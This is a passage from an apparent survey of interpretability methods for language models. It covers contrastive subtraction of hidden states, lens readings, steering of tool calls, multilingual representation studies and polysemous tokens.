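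When no good partner exists, Tuomi subtracts the average state of many other texts of the same length, taken at the same position. For a prompt ending in "the hot dog was", the baseline was the average over 100 English prose sentences. On its own, this average reads as "the", "in" and punctuation. After the subtraction, "delicious" comes first at layer 24, and layer 28 gives "delicious", "cooked" and "hotter". Layer 20 still gives nothing better than "not", "made" and "always", whereas a matched pair already reads as food at that layer.

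The style of the baseline texts matters because subtracting an average over code, lists and web pages removes less of what an ordinary sentence contains. If the baseline texts end in the same word as the target, subtraction also removes the effect of that word.

This method has a more basic problem when used to separate an operation from its answer. A general baseline removes only what is common to all text, so it doesn't remove the "8". In the arithmetic example, the average of the four states is (0, 0, 5). Subtracting it from the "3 + 5" state leaves (1, 1, 0), which still contains both the operation and the answer.

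A compromise is to subtract several matched prompts, one at a time, and average the differences. To isolate the food meaning of "hot dog", Tuomi compares it with an angry dog, a small dog, a pet dog and so on. None of these is edible, so edibility is in every difference, while anger and size are each in only one. In two models where a single pair had failed, averaging improved the rank of the best food word at "dog", from 17 to 3 in Pythia-1.4B and from 60 to 20 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

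The arithmetic shows what averaging can and can't remove. Suppose the target state is $s + e_0$, where $s$ is the property we want and $e_0$ is everything peculiar to this one prompt. The baselines have peculiarities $e_1, \dots, e_N$ of their own. Then the average difference is

$$s + e_0 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i.$$

If the baselines' peculiarities are unrelated, the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so five baselines cut it to about 45% of its size with one. But $e_0$ doesn't shrink, because the same target is in every pair. To remove it, the researcher has to vary the target as well as the baselines.

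For addition and multiplication, this could mean pairing "3 + 5" with "2 × 4", "4 + 2" with "2 × 3", and "7 + 5" with "3 × 4". Subtracting within each pair cancels the shared answer, and averaging across pairs mostly removes the particular operands. But a difference in operand size remains along with the operation. Except for 2 and 2, any two whole numbers above 1 have a smaller sum than product, so multiplications systematically use smaller operands than additions with the same answer. Averaging doesn't remove this difference, or the difference between the signs "+" and "×".

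Tuomi proposes a similar average for relations, taken over the capitals of many countries. Tuomi connects this average to function vectors, which make a model perform a task. The average for relations is only a proposal. Tuomi has tried averaging over contrasts on six cases.

### Subtracting one answer from another

The logit difference that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend is also a subtraction, but of two answers within one run. It equals the log-odds of the two tokens:

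$$\log\frac{p_8}{p_6} = z_8 - z_6 = (u_8 - u_6)\cdot h$$

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely and a small change in the difference between their scores can reverse the choice.

In the four-cell example, $u_8 - u_6$ is (0, 2, 0), so the logit difference keeps the answer and drops the operation. A same-answer subtraction, by contrast, removes the answer.

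*Circuit Fingerprints* uses a direction of this kind to search for components. The method runs "Paris" and "Rome" through the model, each on its own, and subtracts the last-layer state for "Rome" from the one for "Paris" to get the direction. It then measures how each component's output changes between "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and scores the component by how far that change points along the direction.

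On standard tasks this works about as well as some established gradient methods. One measure is the gap between a circuit's behavior and the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match. On Llama 3.2 1B, when the task was to choose the right name to finish a sentence, the gap was 0.02, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for two gradient methods. On multiple-choice questions it was 0.13, compared with 0.13 and 0.05.

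Pushing the model along the answer direction also had nearly the same effect on probabilities as patching in the other prompt's states. On the name task, the probability of the right name fell to 0.014 with the answer direction and to 0 with patching. The logit differences were further apart, at −4.07 and −7.34, so the direction captured only part of what patching changed.

These are good results for finding what decides between two answers, but *Circuit Fingerprints* also treats any component perpendicular to the answer direction as irrelevant to the task. In the four-cell example, the operation, (2, 0, 0), is perpendicular to the answer direction, (0, 2, 0), so a component that writes only the operation would get a direct score of zero. The method could still find this component if a later one uses its output to write the answer, because it passes credit back from later components to earlier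 ones. The scores also come only from the last position in the prompt, and an operation may happen at an earlier position.

### Projecting out the answer token

If the answer's direction is known, why not just delete it? Projecting out a token removes the part of the state that lies along its row:

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot u_8}{\|u_8\|^2}\,u_8$$

Applied to the "3 + 5" state, this gives roughly (1, −0.92, 4.62). The logit of "8" is now zero, as intended, but the logit of "6" has risen from 0 to about 1.85, so the model would output "6". This happens because the row for "8" includes a bit of the common part, so the projection pushes the answer coordinate below zero to compensate. Projecting out the difference $u_8 - u_6$ works better here because it leaves (1, 0, 5), with the two tokens tied and the operation unchanged.

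Both projections left the operation intact only because the example puts it at right angles to the answer. In general, let $\rho$ be the cosine between the direction we want to keep and the one we remove. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the first direction's squared length remains, which is 64% for $\rho = 0.6$. A slanted projection can remove one direction and keep the other whole, but it stretches some states by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 1.25 for $\rho = 0.6$ and 3.2 for $\rho = 0.95$.

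Methods that erase a concept by projection have the same problem. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which these methods removed useful information along with the concept. One of them trains a classifier for the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no classifier works, and each round can remove other information too.

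*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steers models toward using analogies. At high strength, the model got stuck repeating "Imagine". The steering vector overlapped with that token's unembedding row, and projecting the row out shortened the vector by only 1 to 5%. The paper concludes that the direction is mostly about meaning. The small loss of length isn't good evidence for this, but the vector also worked equally well before and after the projection at ordinary strengths, which is decent evidence.

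Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. In a tool call, the model names a program to run, such as one that fetches the weather. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the prompt's last hidden state over two example requests. Subtracting one tool's average from another's gave a steering direction, which they added to a new request to switch the call. Then they removed the parts of the direction along all 15 tools' output tokens, restored its original length, and tried again. The table shows for how many of the 210 ordered pairs of tools the call switched.

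| Model | Middle layer, full direction | Middle layer, tokens removed | Last layer, full direction | Last layer, tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91 | 91 | 120 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 122 | 112 | 148 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 52 | 126 | 0 |

At the last layer, the steering worked almost entirely by raising the score of the tool's name, though only a small part of the vector did this. In a related run on 30 pairs, removing only the target tool's token from the vector at the last layer left 98.5 to 99.6% of the vector's length on average, but the success rate fell from 93–100% to 0–30%. A vector's length is therefore a bad guide to whether it acts through a word.

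In the middle layers, the direction does something other than raise the name's score directly, but it could still represent the name in an earlier form that later layers turn into the token. To test this, Wu and colleagues kept the old vectors but gave every tool a new name, a synonym with a different first token. In Gemma's middle layers, the old vectors produced the right new name in 44 of 210 cases, against 2 for a random direction. The counts were 27 against 4 in Llama and only 13 against 1 in Qwen. Vectors rebuilt with the new names produced the right name in 126 cases in Gemma, 60 in Llama and 132 in Qwen. So part of the direction represents the choice of tool independently of its name, but much of it seems to depend on the name, even at layers where projecting out the token makes no difference.

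### Why the last layer leaves little to subtract

A matched pair avoids the need to choose a direction to delete, but it relies on the two predictions being the same, and Tuomi's third rule requires only the same top token. Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 99% after "3 + 5 =", but gives "8" 60% and "eight" 30% after the spider question. The top token is "8" in both cases, but the difference will still contain a strong reading of "eight", which comes from how people write about spiders rather than from recall.

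Unlikely tokens can also be misleading. If "plus" has a probability of one in a million after one prompt and one in a billion after the other, its logit relative to "8" differs by about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) between the prompts. That difference could easily put "plus" first in the list, even though the model will almost never write it.

Xu measures this mismatch between logits and predictions. When two tokens each have probability 1/2, raising one logit by $\epsilon$ and lowering the other by $\epsilon$ gives a squared logit change of $2\epsilon^2$ and changes the prediction by about $\epsilon^2/2$. The same logit changes to two improbable tokens barely move the prediction. A contrastive list ranks tokens by logit changes, so it gives both cases equal weight. Comparing the probabilities of all the leading candidates would be a sensible check before calling a pair matched.

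What if the predictions really are identical, for every token? Then at the last layer there is almost nothing left to find. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two final states after normalization. Identical probabilities mean that the logits can differ only by the same constant for every token, because softmax ignores a shared shift:

$$W_U(u_1 - u_2) = (c, c, \dots, c)$$

Subtracting the average row from every row of $W_U$ removes the constant. Call the result $\bar{W}$. Then

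$$\bar{W}(u_1 - u_2) = 0.$$

If $\bar{W}$ has full rank, meaning that any change to the state changes some logits relative to others, then $u_1 = u_2$. The hidden states before normalization can then differ only in what normalization removes, which is their overall length and, in some models, the average of their coordinates.

In the four-cell example, two different states could give identical predictions because there were three coordinates and only two tokens, which left room for an operation that affected neither token. A real vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Pythia-1B, for example, has 50,304 rows in its unembedding for 2,048 coordinates. Adding a third token, "plus", to the four-cell example shows the effect on a small scale. The predictions no longer match, since "8" gets 57% after the sum and 74% after the spider question.

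Xu computed how strongly the unembedding amplifies each direction in ten models. Only the two Qwen models had directions with almost no effect on the logits, three of 2,048 in one and two of 4,096 in the other. Even among the weakest 5% of directions, the average squared effect was 31 to 41% of the average over all directions. These models therefore have no large subspace at the last layer that could hold an operation without affecting the logits.

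Two last-layer states can differ noticeably and still give nearly identical predictions, because the difference might affect only the logits of improbable tokens. But we would learn little from that difference about how the model reached its answer. Earlier layers are the place to look, because two states there can differ in the operation even if later layers bring them to the same final state.

Reading earlier layers brings back the problem that the unembedding may not fit them. The other lenses can help, because subtraction works with any linear map. With the tuned lens, for instance, the offset $b_\ell$ cancels:

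$$(A_\ell h_c + b_\ell) - (A_\ell h_k + b_\ell) = A_\ell(h_c - h_k)$$

That offset accounts for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in the first third of the model, so the tuned lens probably adds little when applied to differences in those layers. The Jacobian lens avoids this problem because it has no offset.

### The same distinction in different words

Even when a pair is well matched and read at a good layer, the resulting words depend on the particular network. Tuomi tested this with five versions of Pythia-410M that had the same design, vocabulary and training data but started from different random numbers. The test used four contrasts: good versus bad films, hot versus cold metal, tomorrow versus yesterday, and French versus Japanese.

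The average overlap between the top-10 lists of two versions was 0.08. Overlap is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of different tokens across both lists, so 0.08 corresponds to one or two shared tokens. For nationality, all five lists had "Alger" near the top, followed by France, Québec or Belgium. The film lists contained mostly fragments and unrelated words, such as "aug" in one version, "capturing" in another and "tails" in a third.

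The distinction was much more stable. Before the comparison, Tuomi chose words for each side of a contrast, then checked whether the difference raised the correct side's words above the other's. It did in all 20 combinations of network and contrast. Tuomi advises trusting the distinction and treating the individual words as illustrations.

But three of the four contrasts make this test fairly easy. Their prompts end in "hot" or "cold", "tomorrow" or "yesterday", and "French" or "Japanese", and Tuomi takes the reading at those words, which breaks the rule about matching the current token. Any working model will have different states at "hot" and "cold". The film contrast is more informative because both sentences continue with "and I" after "wonderful" or "terrible", and Tuomi takes the reading at "I". This contrast held in all five networks.

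The choice of examples is also a reason for caution. Tuomi built every pair by hand, published the most illustrative of several hundred readings, and judged by eye whether a list of words made sense. Tuomi acknowledges all this, writing of the method that "what it surfaces is chosen, not discovered". Because of these choices, nobody knows how often a reasonable pair gives a readable result. A study could measure this by fixing its prompts and expected words beforehand and reporting every reading.

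Some distinctions may never show up in the vocabulary. If the model stores an operation along directions that don't overlap with any token's row, better matching and more averaging will reduce the noise but still reveal no word, as with the (2, 0, 0) before we added "plus". Tuomi leaves open how common this is. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) suggests it could be fairly common, at least in a weaker form. It trained steering vectors for reasoning at different depths and read them through the unembedding. The vectors for the lower and middle layers steered the model well even though they favored no particular tokens, while those for the top layers gave much clearer words but steered less well.

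## What do answers in several languages reveal?

Subtraction compares two prompts with the same next word to find what differs between them. Translation allows the reverse comparison. When we ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the words of both the question and the answer change, but the operation and the operand stay the same. Translation is therefore a natural experiment, because existing languages supply variation that a researcher would otherwise have to design.

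Overlap between languages can confound the experiment. Some words look the same in two languages, such as "animal" in English and French, and prompts in different languages often share punctuation and layout. Researchers therefore have to remove the shared words. They also have to vary the operand and the operation to tell those two apart.

### English words on the way to Chinese ones

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, ran an early version of this experiment on Meta's Llama 2 models. They gave the models three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, "fleur", which the model should translate as 花 ("flower"). In the repetition task, the model only copies a word. In the cloze task, it fills in a word missing from a sentence, such as "ball" in a description of something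 people use to play soccer.

The study used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. For German, French and Russian, it excluded every word that starts with the same token as its English translation. Otherwise, a reading of "animal" during a French prompt would count as evidence for both French and English.

They then applied the logit lens at the last position of each prompt. On the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English version had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English version's probability rose sharply around the middle. The Chinese word became more probable than the English one later, and its probability jumped in the last five layers. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the English word was the more probable of the two from about layer 41 to layer 70 on translation into Chinese.

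English makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese only 0.13%, so it is tempting to conclude that the model translates the question into English, answers it, and translates back. Wendler and colleagues thought this was too simple, because the states pointed mostly away from the vocabulary. They measured this with a quantity they call token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs of tokens}}$$

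$E$ would be 100% if the state were as close to the vocabulary as a typical token is. It was only about 20% while English led, and it rose to 30% when Chinese took over. The middle layers may therefore work in a "concept space" where the idea of a flower lies somewhat closer to "flower" than to 花.

The repetition task complicates this a little. English still came first in German, French and Russian, even though copying a word shouldn't require a detour through English. In Chinese, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokens explain the difference. All of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French ones, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones. The model seems to rely less on the English-looking stage when a language has its own token for a word.

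### Patching the language and the concept separately

A lens can't show whether the model uses the concept apart from its language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model represents the concept and the language independently, and needs one way of producing words for each output language. Under the second, a concept is always tied to its language, and the model needs a separate translation process for every pair of languages.

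They began with two prompts for Llama 2 7B. One asks for the word "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the other asks for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They took the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt and patched it into the second at the same layer. The answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | nothing |
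| 12 to 16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | the language |
| from about 17 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | the language and the concept |

The model therefore determines the output language at the last position a few layers before it adds the concept there. Between those layers, a patch can change one without changing the other. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order in a parallel study of factual recall, so the order probably depends on the task.

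They got the fourth combination, "book" in Chinese, by patching at a different position. They replaced the states at the word to be translated, from one layer through all the later ones, and left the rest of the Chinese prompt unchanged. This worked from any starting layer up to 15. Both hypotheses allow this result, however, because a German "book" could still go through a German-to-Chinese process.

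To decide between them, they averaged the states for "book" over five prompts with different input and output languages. If each state is a concept part plus a language part, the average is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language } i},$$

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language can't be separated, the average should be a muddle of five language-specific books. The model translated the average into Chinese better than it translated a state from a single language. Averaging over different example words while keeping the languages fixed gave no such gain, so the improvement didn't come from averaging alone. Dumas and colleagues saw the same improvement in five other models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models could also write a definition of the averaged concept, about as well as when they saw the word itself.

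This is good evidence for a shared concept, but it doesn't show that the separation is complete. Each state may also have a part that belongs to one concept in one language, such as a connotation that "Buch" has and "libro" lacks. If these parts are unrelated across languages, averaging shrinks them. The average could then work better because it removes a part where concept and language were entangled. The words tested were also simple and easy to picture. Dumas and colleagues mention "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, as a kind of concept they didn't test.

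The operation is also the same in every prompt, namely translation. These experiments separate the operand from the language, but they provide little evidence about whether an operation can be shared in the same way.

### Three swaps on one question

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, French and Chinese, for the opposite of "small", "petit" and 小. They traced the features behind each answer and found much the same structure in all three languages, with features for smallness and for antonyms leading to features for largeness. Other features track the text's language, partly from the opening quotation mark before the answer, and help to choose between "big", "grand" and 大.

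They then replaced one component at a time, in each language.

| What they replaced | Where | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym features, with synonym features | middle layers, last position | a synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Smallness features, with heat features | early layers, at the word "small" | an opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Features for the prompt's language, with those for another | first few layers, last position | "big" in the other language |

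The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. The first swap matters most because features that merely represented largeness would also appear in all three languages, but replacing them shouldn't turn a request for an opposite into a request for a synonym. The operand swap also supports the interpretation that the antonym features represent finding an opposite, because they were left unchanged and then applied to "hot".

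The synonym swap also left the features upstream of it unchanged and weakened the features that make words for "large" more likely. The vectors that determine when the synonym and antonym features activate all have positive dot products with each other, so the swap doesn't just reverse the sign of a single direction.

However, Lindsey and colleagues had to raise the synonym features well above their normal activity to swap the operation. They set the features to six times normal, and the answer changed at about four times. The threshold was similar in all three languages, as we'd expect from a shared mechanism. But when the model finds synonyms without intervention, normal activity is enough. The swap probably removes only part of what makes the model find an opposite, and the rest still favors "big" until the synonym features outweigh it.

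The amount of sharing also depends on how one counts. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after the researchers pruned the less influential features. A feature can be active in every language but affect the answer much more in one than in another, so the first count measures shared representation and the second is closer to measuring shared use. Neither count is evidence that the model runs exactly the same computation for all three prompts.

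The graphs also omit a crucial step. The antonym features seem to act largely by changing where the model attends, but the method holds attention patterns fixed. We therefore know that these features select the operation, but not how the model gets from "small" to "large". This is also a single question, which the researchers selected because it worked well. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

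"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also compares paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. It measures overlap as the number of features active anywhere in both versions divided by the number active in either. Translations shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did in the middle layers, but few in the first and last layers. The overlap was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. This supports the view that languages share features in general, though most of these features presumably represent the paragraph's topic rather than an operation.

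### Changing 大 through English

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that makes English look more important. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" alongside 大 ("big"). The researchers swapped the state's components along the lens directions for these English words with its components along the directions for "long" and "longer", leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model then answered 长 ("long").

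The direction that the lens labels "big" affects a Chinese answer. If the direction only made the English token more likely, it should not have affected the choice between two Chinese words. The model could be finding the English word first and then translating it. The direction could also stand for largeness in any language, and be labeled "big" because that is the word it most often leads to.

The lens also showed "Chinese", and the paper suggests that the model uses this to determine which language to translate its answer into. A different experiment in the same paper makes similar conclusions risky.

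The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the lens direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. After a Spanish-to-French swap, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model uses this direction to name a language but apparently not to keep writing in it, so the word "Chinese" in the lens may have little to do with why the answer comes out as 大.

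### Do models think in English?

People who say that a model "thinks in English" may mean any of three things:

1. The model uses the same features for several languages.
2. The states in its middle layers are closer to English words than to other words.
3. English is the default output, which the model produces unless something pushes it toward another language.

The first claim doesn't imply the other two, since a model could use the same features across languages without favoring any of them. The second and third claims are also distinct, because a state could look English through a lens even if the model had no tendency to answer in English.

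Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a strong version of the second claim. They had four open models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a calm lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English, but equivalents of function words such as "du" and "le" did not. In general, English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for function words. For Mandarin, they appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages.

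Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, inflate these figures for some languages, and Schut and colleagues mark that portion separately. Shared spelling can't explain the Mandarin results.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models toward topics, using vectors built from sentences in different languages. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal space the language of the vectors shouldn't matter. But English vectors could work better even in a universal space, because a model that has read far more English may represent English sentences with less noise, which would give cleaner vectors for a shared concept. The improvement that Dumas and colleagues got from averaging over languages suggests that such noise matters.

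Another of their results fits a shared space quite well. They asked for a country's capital in two languages and mixed the hidden states from the two versions of the question in varying proportions. Accuracy stayed roughly between the accuracies for the two languages, as it should if the fact and the language are separate parts of the state. But the mixtures tended to produce answers in English, which supports the third claim.

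Models trained on other data look less English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on translation. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 with BLOOM on factual questions. All of these readings come from the logit lens.

| Model | Training | Languages visible in the middle or later layers |
|---|---|---|
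| Llama 2 7B | 89.7% English | mostly English |
| BLOOM 560M | 31.3% English | English, French, Spanish, German and others |
| Aya-23-8B | a more balanced mix, tuned on 23 languages | several, with English strongest |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | Llama 2 with further training on Chinese | mostly Chinese |

Trinley and colleagues illustrate their result with translation from English into Chinese, where some of the English could come from the prompt, but they found differences between the models across 54 translation tasks. The result for BLOOM needs more caution because the logit lens is unreliable on that model. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that models in general work in English. Llama 2 appears to do so, but a version of it with more Chinese training appears to work in Chinese instead.

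A model's size may also affect which language it favors internally. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave multiple-choice questions to Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. At each layer, they compared the probability of the answers in the prompt's language with that of their English translations. In the middle layers, the smaller models favored English, while the larger ones favored the prompt's language. This seems to conflict with the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features across languages than a smaller model does. But the two studies used different measures, and a model could share most of its features and still strongly represent the prompt's wording. The prompt also contains the answer choices, so a larger model might only be better at keeping them available to copy.

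### Training models without English

Comparing existing models can't show what causes the sharing, because they differ in size, tokenizer and much else. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. The main ones have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. Across these models, English made up 20% to 90% of the training text, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. One more model was trained without any English.

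For each feature, they counted how often it was active in each language and turned the counts into proportions $p_l$. The feature's multilingual score is the entropy of these proportions, divided by its maximum:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again toward the end. Scores in the model without English followed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. So shared features don't require English or any other dominant language. This is the clearest result in the dispute, although the models are very small and a 4-layer version didn't show the pattern.

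The training mixture did affect how languages shared features. Each language had a small set of late features that were active on 50 to 100% of its tokens. As the proportion of English in the mixture grew, the overlap between the other languages' sets and the English set rose from 77% to 84%. Dominant languages also had fewer such features of their own. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that English is the default output and needs less explicit support.

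Lindsey and colleagues found a more detailed version of this default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers in English unless other features redirect the output. The shared features for largeness have a stronger direct effect on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which depend more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. An English quotation mark has little direct effect on "large" and mostly suppresses features that would have made the English word less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely.

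Together, these studies provide strong evidence that models share features across languages and fairly good evidence that they use English as a default, at least when trained mostly on English. In many models, the middle layers are closer to English words when measured with the logit lens, but the lens itself may account for a good part of this result.

### How much of the English comes from the lens?

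A lens has to name every state with tokens, even when the state has no language. A small made-up example shows how this can produce English. Suppose the state has one coordinate for the concept of a flower and one for "write in Chinese", and that the unembedding rows are:

$$u_{\text{flower}} = (0.8,\ 0), \qquad u_{花} = (0.6,\ 0.3)$$

The English row is slightly better aligned with the concept, perhaps because "flower" appeared much more often in the training data. In the middle layers the state is (10, 0), which represents the concept but no language. The logits are 8 for "flower" and 6 for 花, so the lens makes "flower" $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as 花. Later the model adds the language, and the state becomes (10, 10). The logits are now 8 and 9, so 花 is about 2.7 times as probable as "flower".

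The concept coordinate never changed and the model never translated anything, although the lens showed English turning into Chinese. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so a modest difference in alignment looked like a large preference.

Switching to the tuned lens doesn't settle whether the state is English, because that lens would tend to give the Chinese output even if the state were English. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The tokenizer also favors English, since fewer words in other languages have their own token.

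Interventions are better evidence than readings, but the ones so far fit both interpretations. Replacing "big" with "long" would change the Chinese answer whether the direction stood for an English word or for a concept near it. A more informative test would use meanings that share a word in English but not in another language. "Light" can mean the opposite of heavy or the opposite of dark, while French has separate words, "léger" and "clair". The two French meanings should become harder to tell apart in the middle layers if the model goes through the English word, but stay distinct if it uses a concept near that word.

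### When only one language gets the answer wrong

Mistakes can show which stage of a model's computation failed. Llama 2 names the capital of Canada correctly in English, but when Wang and colleagues asked in Chinese, it answered 多伦多 ("Toronto"). The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, so the failure apparently came after the model had computed the right answer.

To find the layers at which different kinds of information appear, Wang and colleagues compared hidden states across languages for three kinds of pairs: the same fact, two facts with the same relation (the capitals of Canada and Spain), and two facts with different relations (the capital of Canada and the official language of Spain). In Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the states for different relations became less similar at around layer 9. The states for the same relation but different answers became less similar from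 layer 12. Translations of the same fact stayed similar until about layer 28. In the terms of the antonym example, the model represents the operation first, then computes the result, and then moves toward a particular language. However, the early stage could just reflect the meaning of the word "capital" in the prompt rather than the lookup itself.

When the model was right in English and wrong in another language, the correct answer usually rose in the middle layers, and the wrong one overtook it near the end. If the last layers cause these errors, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear map from layer 30 of Llama 2 to the final state, using questions the model had answered correctly, and used it in place of the layers in between. Average accuracy across languages rose from 71.5% to 76.1%. In BLOOM, a similar shortcut raised it from 43.2% to 51.7%.

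Reading the top token from the same layers and translating it gave an accuracy of only 13.9% in Llama 2. Translation caused some of the errors, because translating the questions into English and the answers back also lowered accuracy, to 53.9%. But the low accuracy still suggests that the middle layers seldom contain a finished English answer that needs only translation. The linear map did better because it used the whole state.

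Some language-specific errors happen early. Harrasse and colleagues found that their tokenizer often splits Arabic words into small pieces, even though they had trained it on equal amounts of each language. The first few layers then have to reassemble the words, and the features in the middle layers are weaker. The model may then never apply the operation to the right operand. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower in languages where the model's states were further from English, and that steering toward English improved the smaller models. An average over many errors, like the one Wang and colleagues report, can hide a minority that went wrong much earlier.

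Even the Canadian example is more than a failure of wording, because Toronto is a different city from Ottawa, and one that Chinese text about Canada may well mention more often. If the late layers only turned a finished result into Chinese, we'd expect a misspelling, a rare synonym or an answer in the wrong language. To produce "Toronto", they must either add an association or strengthen a competing answer already in the state. So the last layers of Llama 2 affect which answer the model gives as well as its language.

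## What lies behind a word with several meanings or several routes to it?

A model writes the same token for "bank" whether the word means the edge of a river or a place to keep money. It can also reach the same token in different ways. It may produce "5" by adding or by recalling a date, and it may begin a refusal with "I" because a request is dangerous or because it lacks the information to answer.

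### One row for two meanings

The unembedding has one row for each token. Whichever bank a sentence is about, the model has to raise the same score, $u_{\text{bank}}\cdot h$, and training rewards it for the probability of the token, whatever the sense. Ansell, Bravo-Marquez and Pfahringer (2021), in *PolyLM*, write a word's probability as a sum over its senses:

$$P(\text{bank}) = P(\text{bank}_{\text{river}}) + P(\text{bank}_{\text{money}})$$

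An ordinary model computes only the left-hand side. PolyLM computes the right-hand side, using eight output rows for each of about 10,000 words. *Multi-Sense Language Modelling* (Lekkas, Schneider-Kamp and Augenstein, 2020) instead presents a model that predicts the next word and then its sense. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) adds a pathway for senses, which standard models lack, to an already trained model without changing the original weights.

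Suppose a model reads "He rowed the boat to the" and "She deposited the check at the", and predicts "bank" after both. In a made-up version with two coordinates, the first sentence gives the state (3, 0), where the first coordinate stands for rivers, and the second gives (0, 3), where the second coordinate stands for money. With three tokens in the vocabulary, the predictions are:

| Token | Row in the unembedding | After "rowed the boat to the" | After "deposited the check at the" |
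|---|---|---|---|
| bank | (1, 1) | logit 3, 63% | logit 3, 63% |
| shore | (0.8, 0) | logit 2.4, 34% | logit 0, 3% |
| branch | (0, 0.8) | logit 0, 3% | logit 2.4, 34% |

"Bank" gets the same score in both states, but the second-ranked word shows which sense is meant. Subtracting one state from the other, as in the section on subtraction, cancels "bank" and puts "shore" and "branch" at opposite ends of the list.

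The row for "bank" points partly toward rivers and partly toward money because it has to work in both contexts. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) found such mixtures in older systems that give every word one fixed vector. The vector for "tie" was close to a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, such as the item of clothing and the drawn match. Ansell and colleagues illustrate a side effect of this mixing, in which "left" and "wrong" end up too close together because each is close to a different sense of "right".

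Lenses have the same limitation. The Jacobian lens also assigns one direction to each token, as the formula in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) makes plain:

$$v_{\ell,\text{bank}}^{\mathsf T} = u_{\text{bank}}^{\mathsf T} J_\ell$$

If "bank" is at the top of the lens's list, we have to look further down for a word like "shore" or "branch" to learn which meaning it has.

At the last layer, the sense of "bank" can be detected only from the probabilities of those other words. Two last-layer states that give every token the same probability must be nearly identical, as the section on subtraction showed. So if a model gave every token the same probability in both sentences, its last hidden state would contain almost no trace of the sense, though earlier layers still could.

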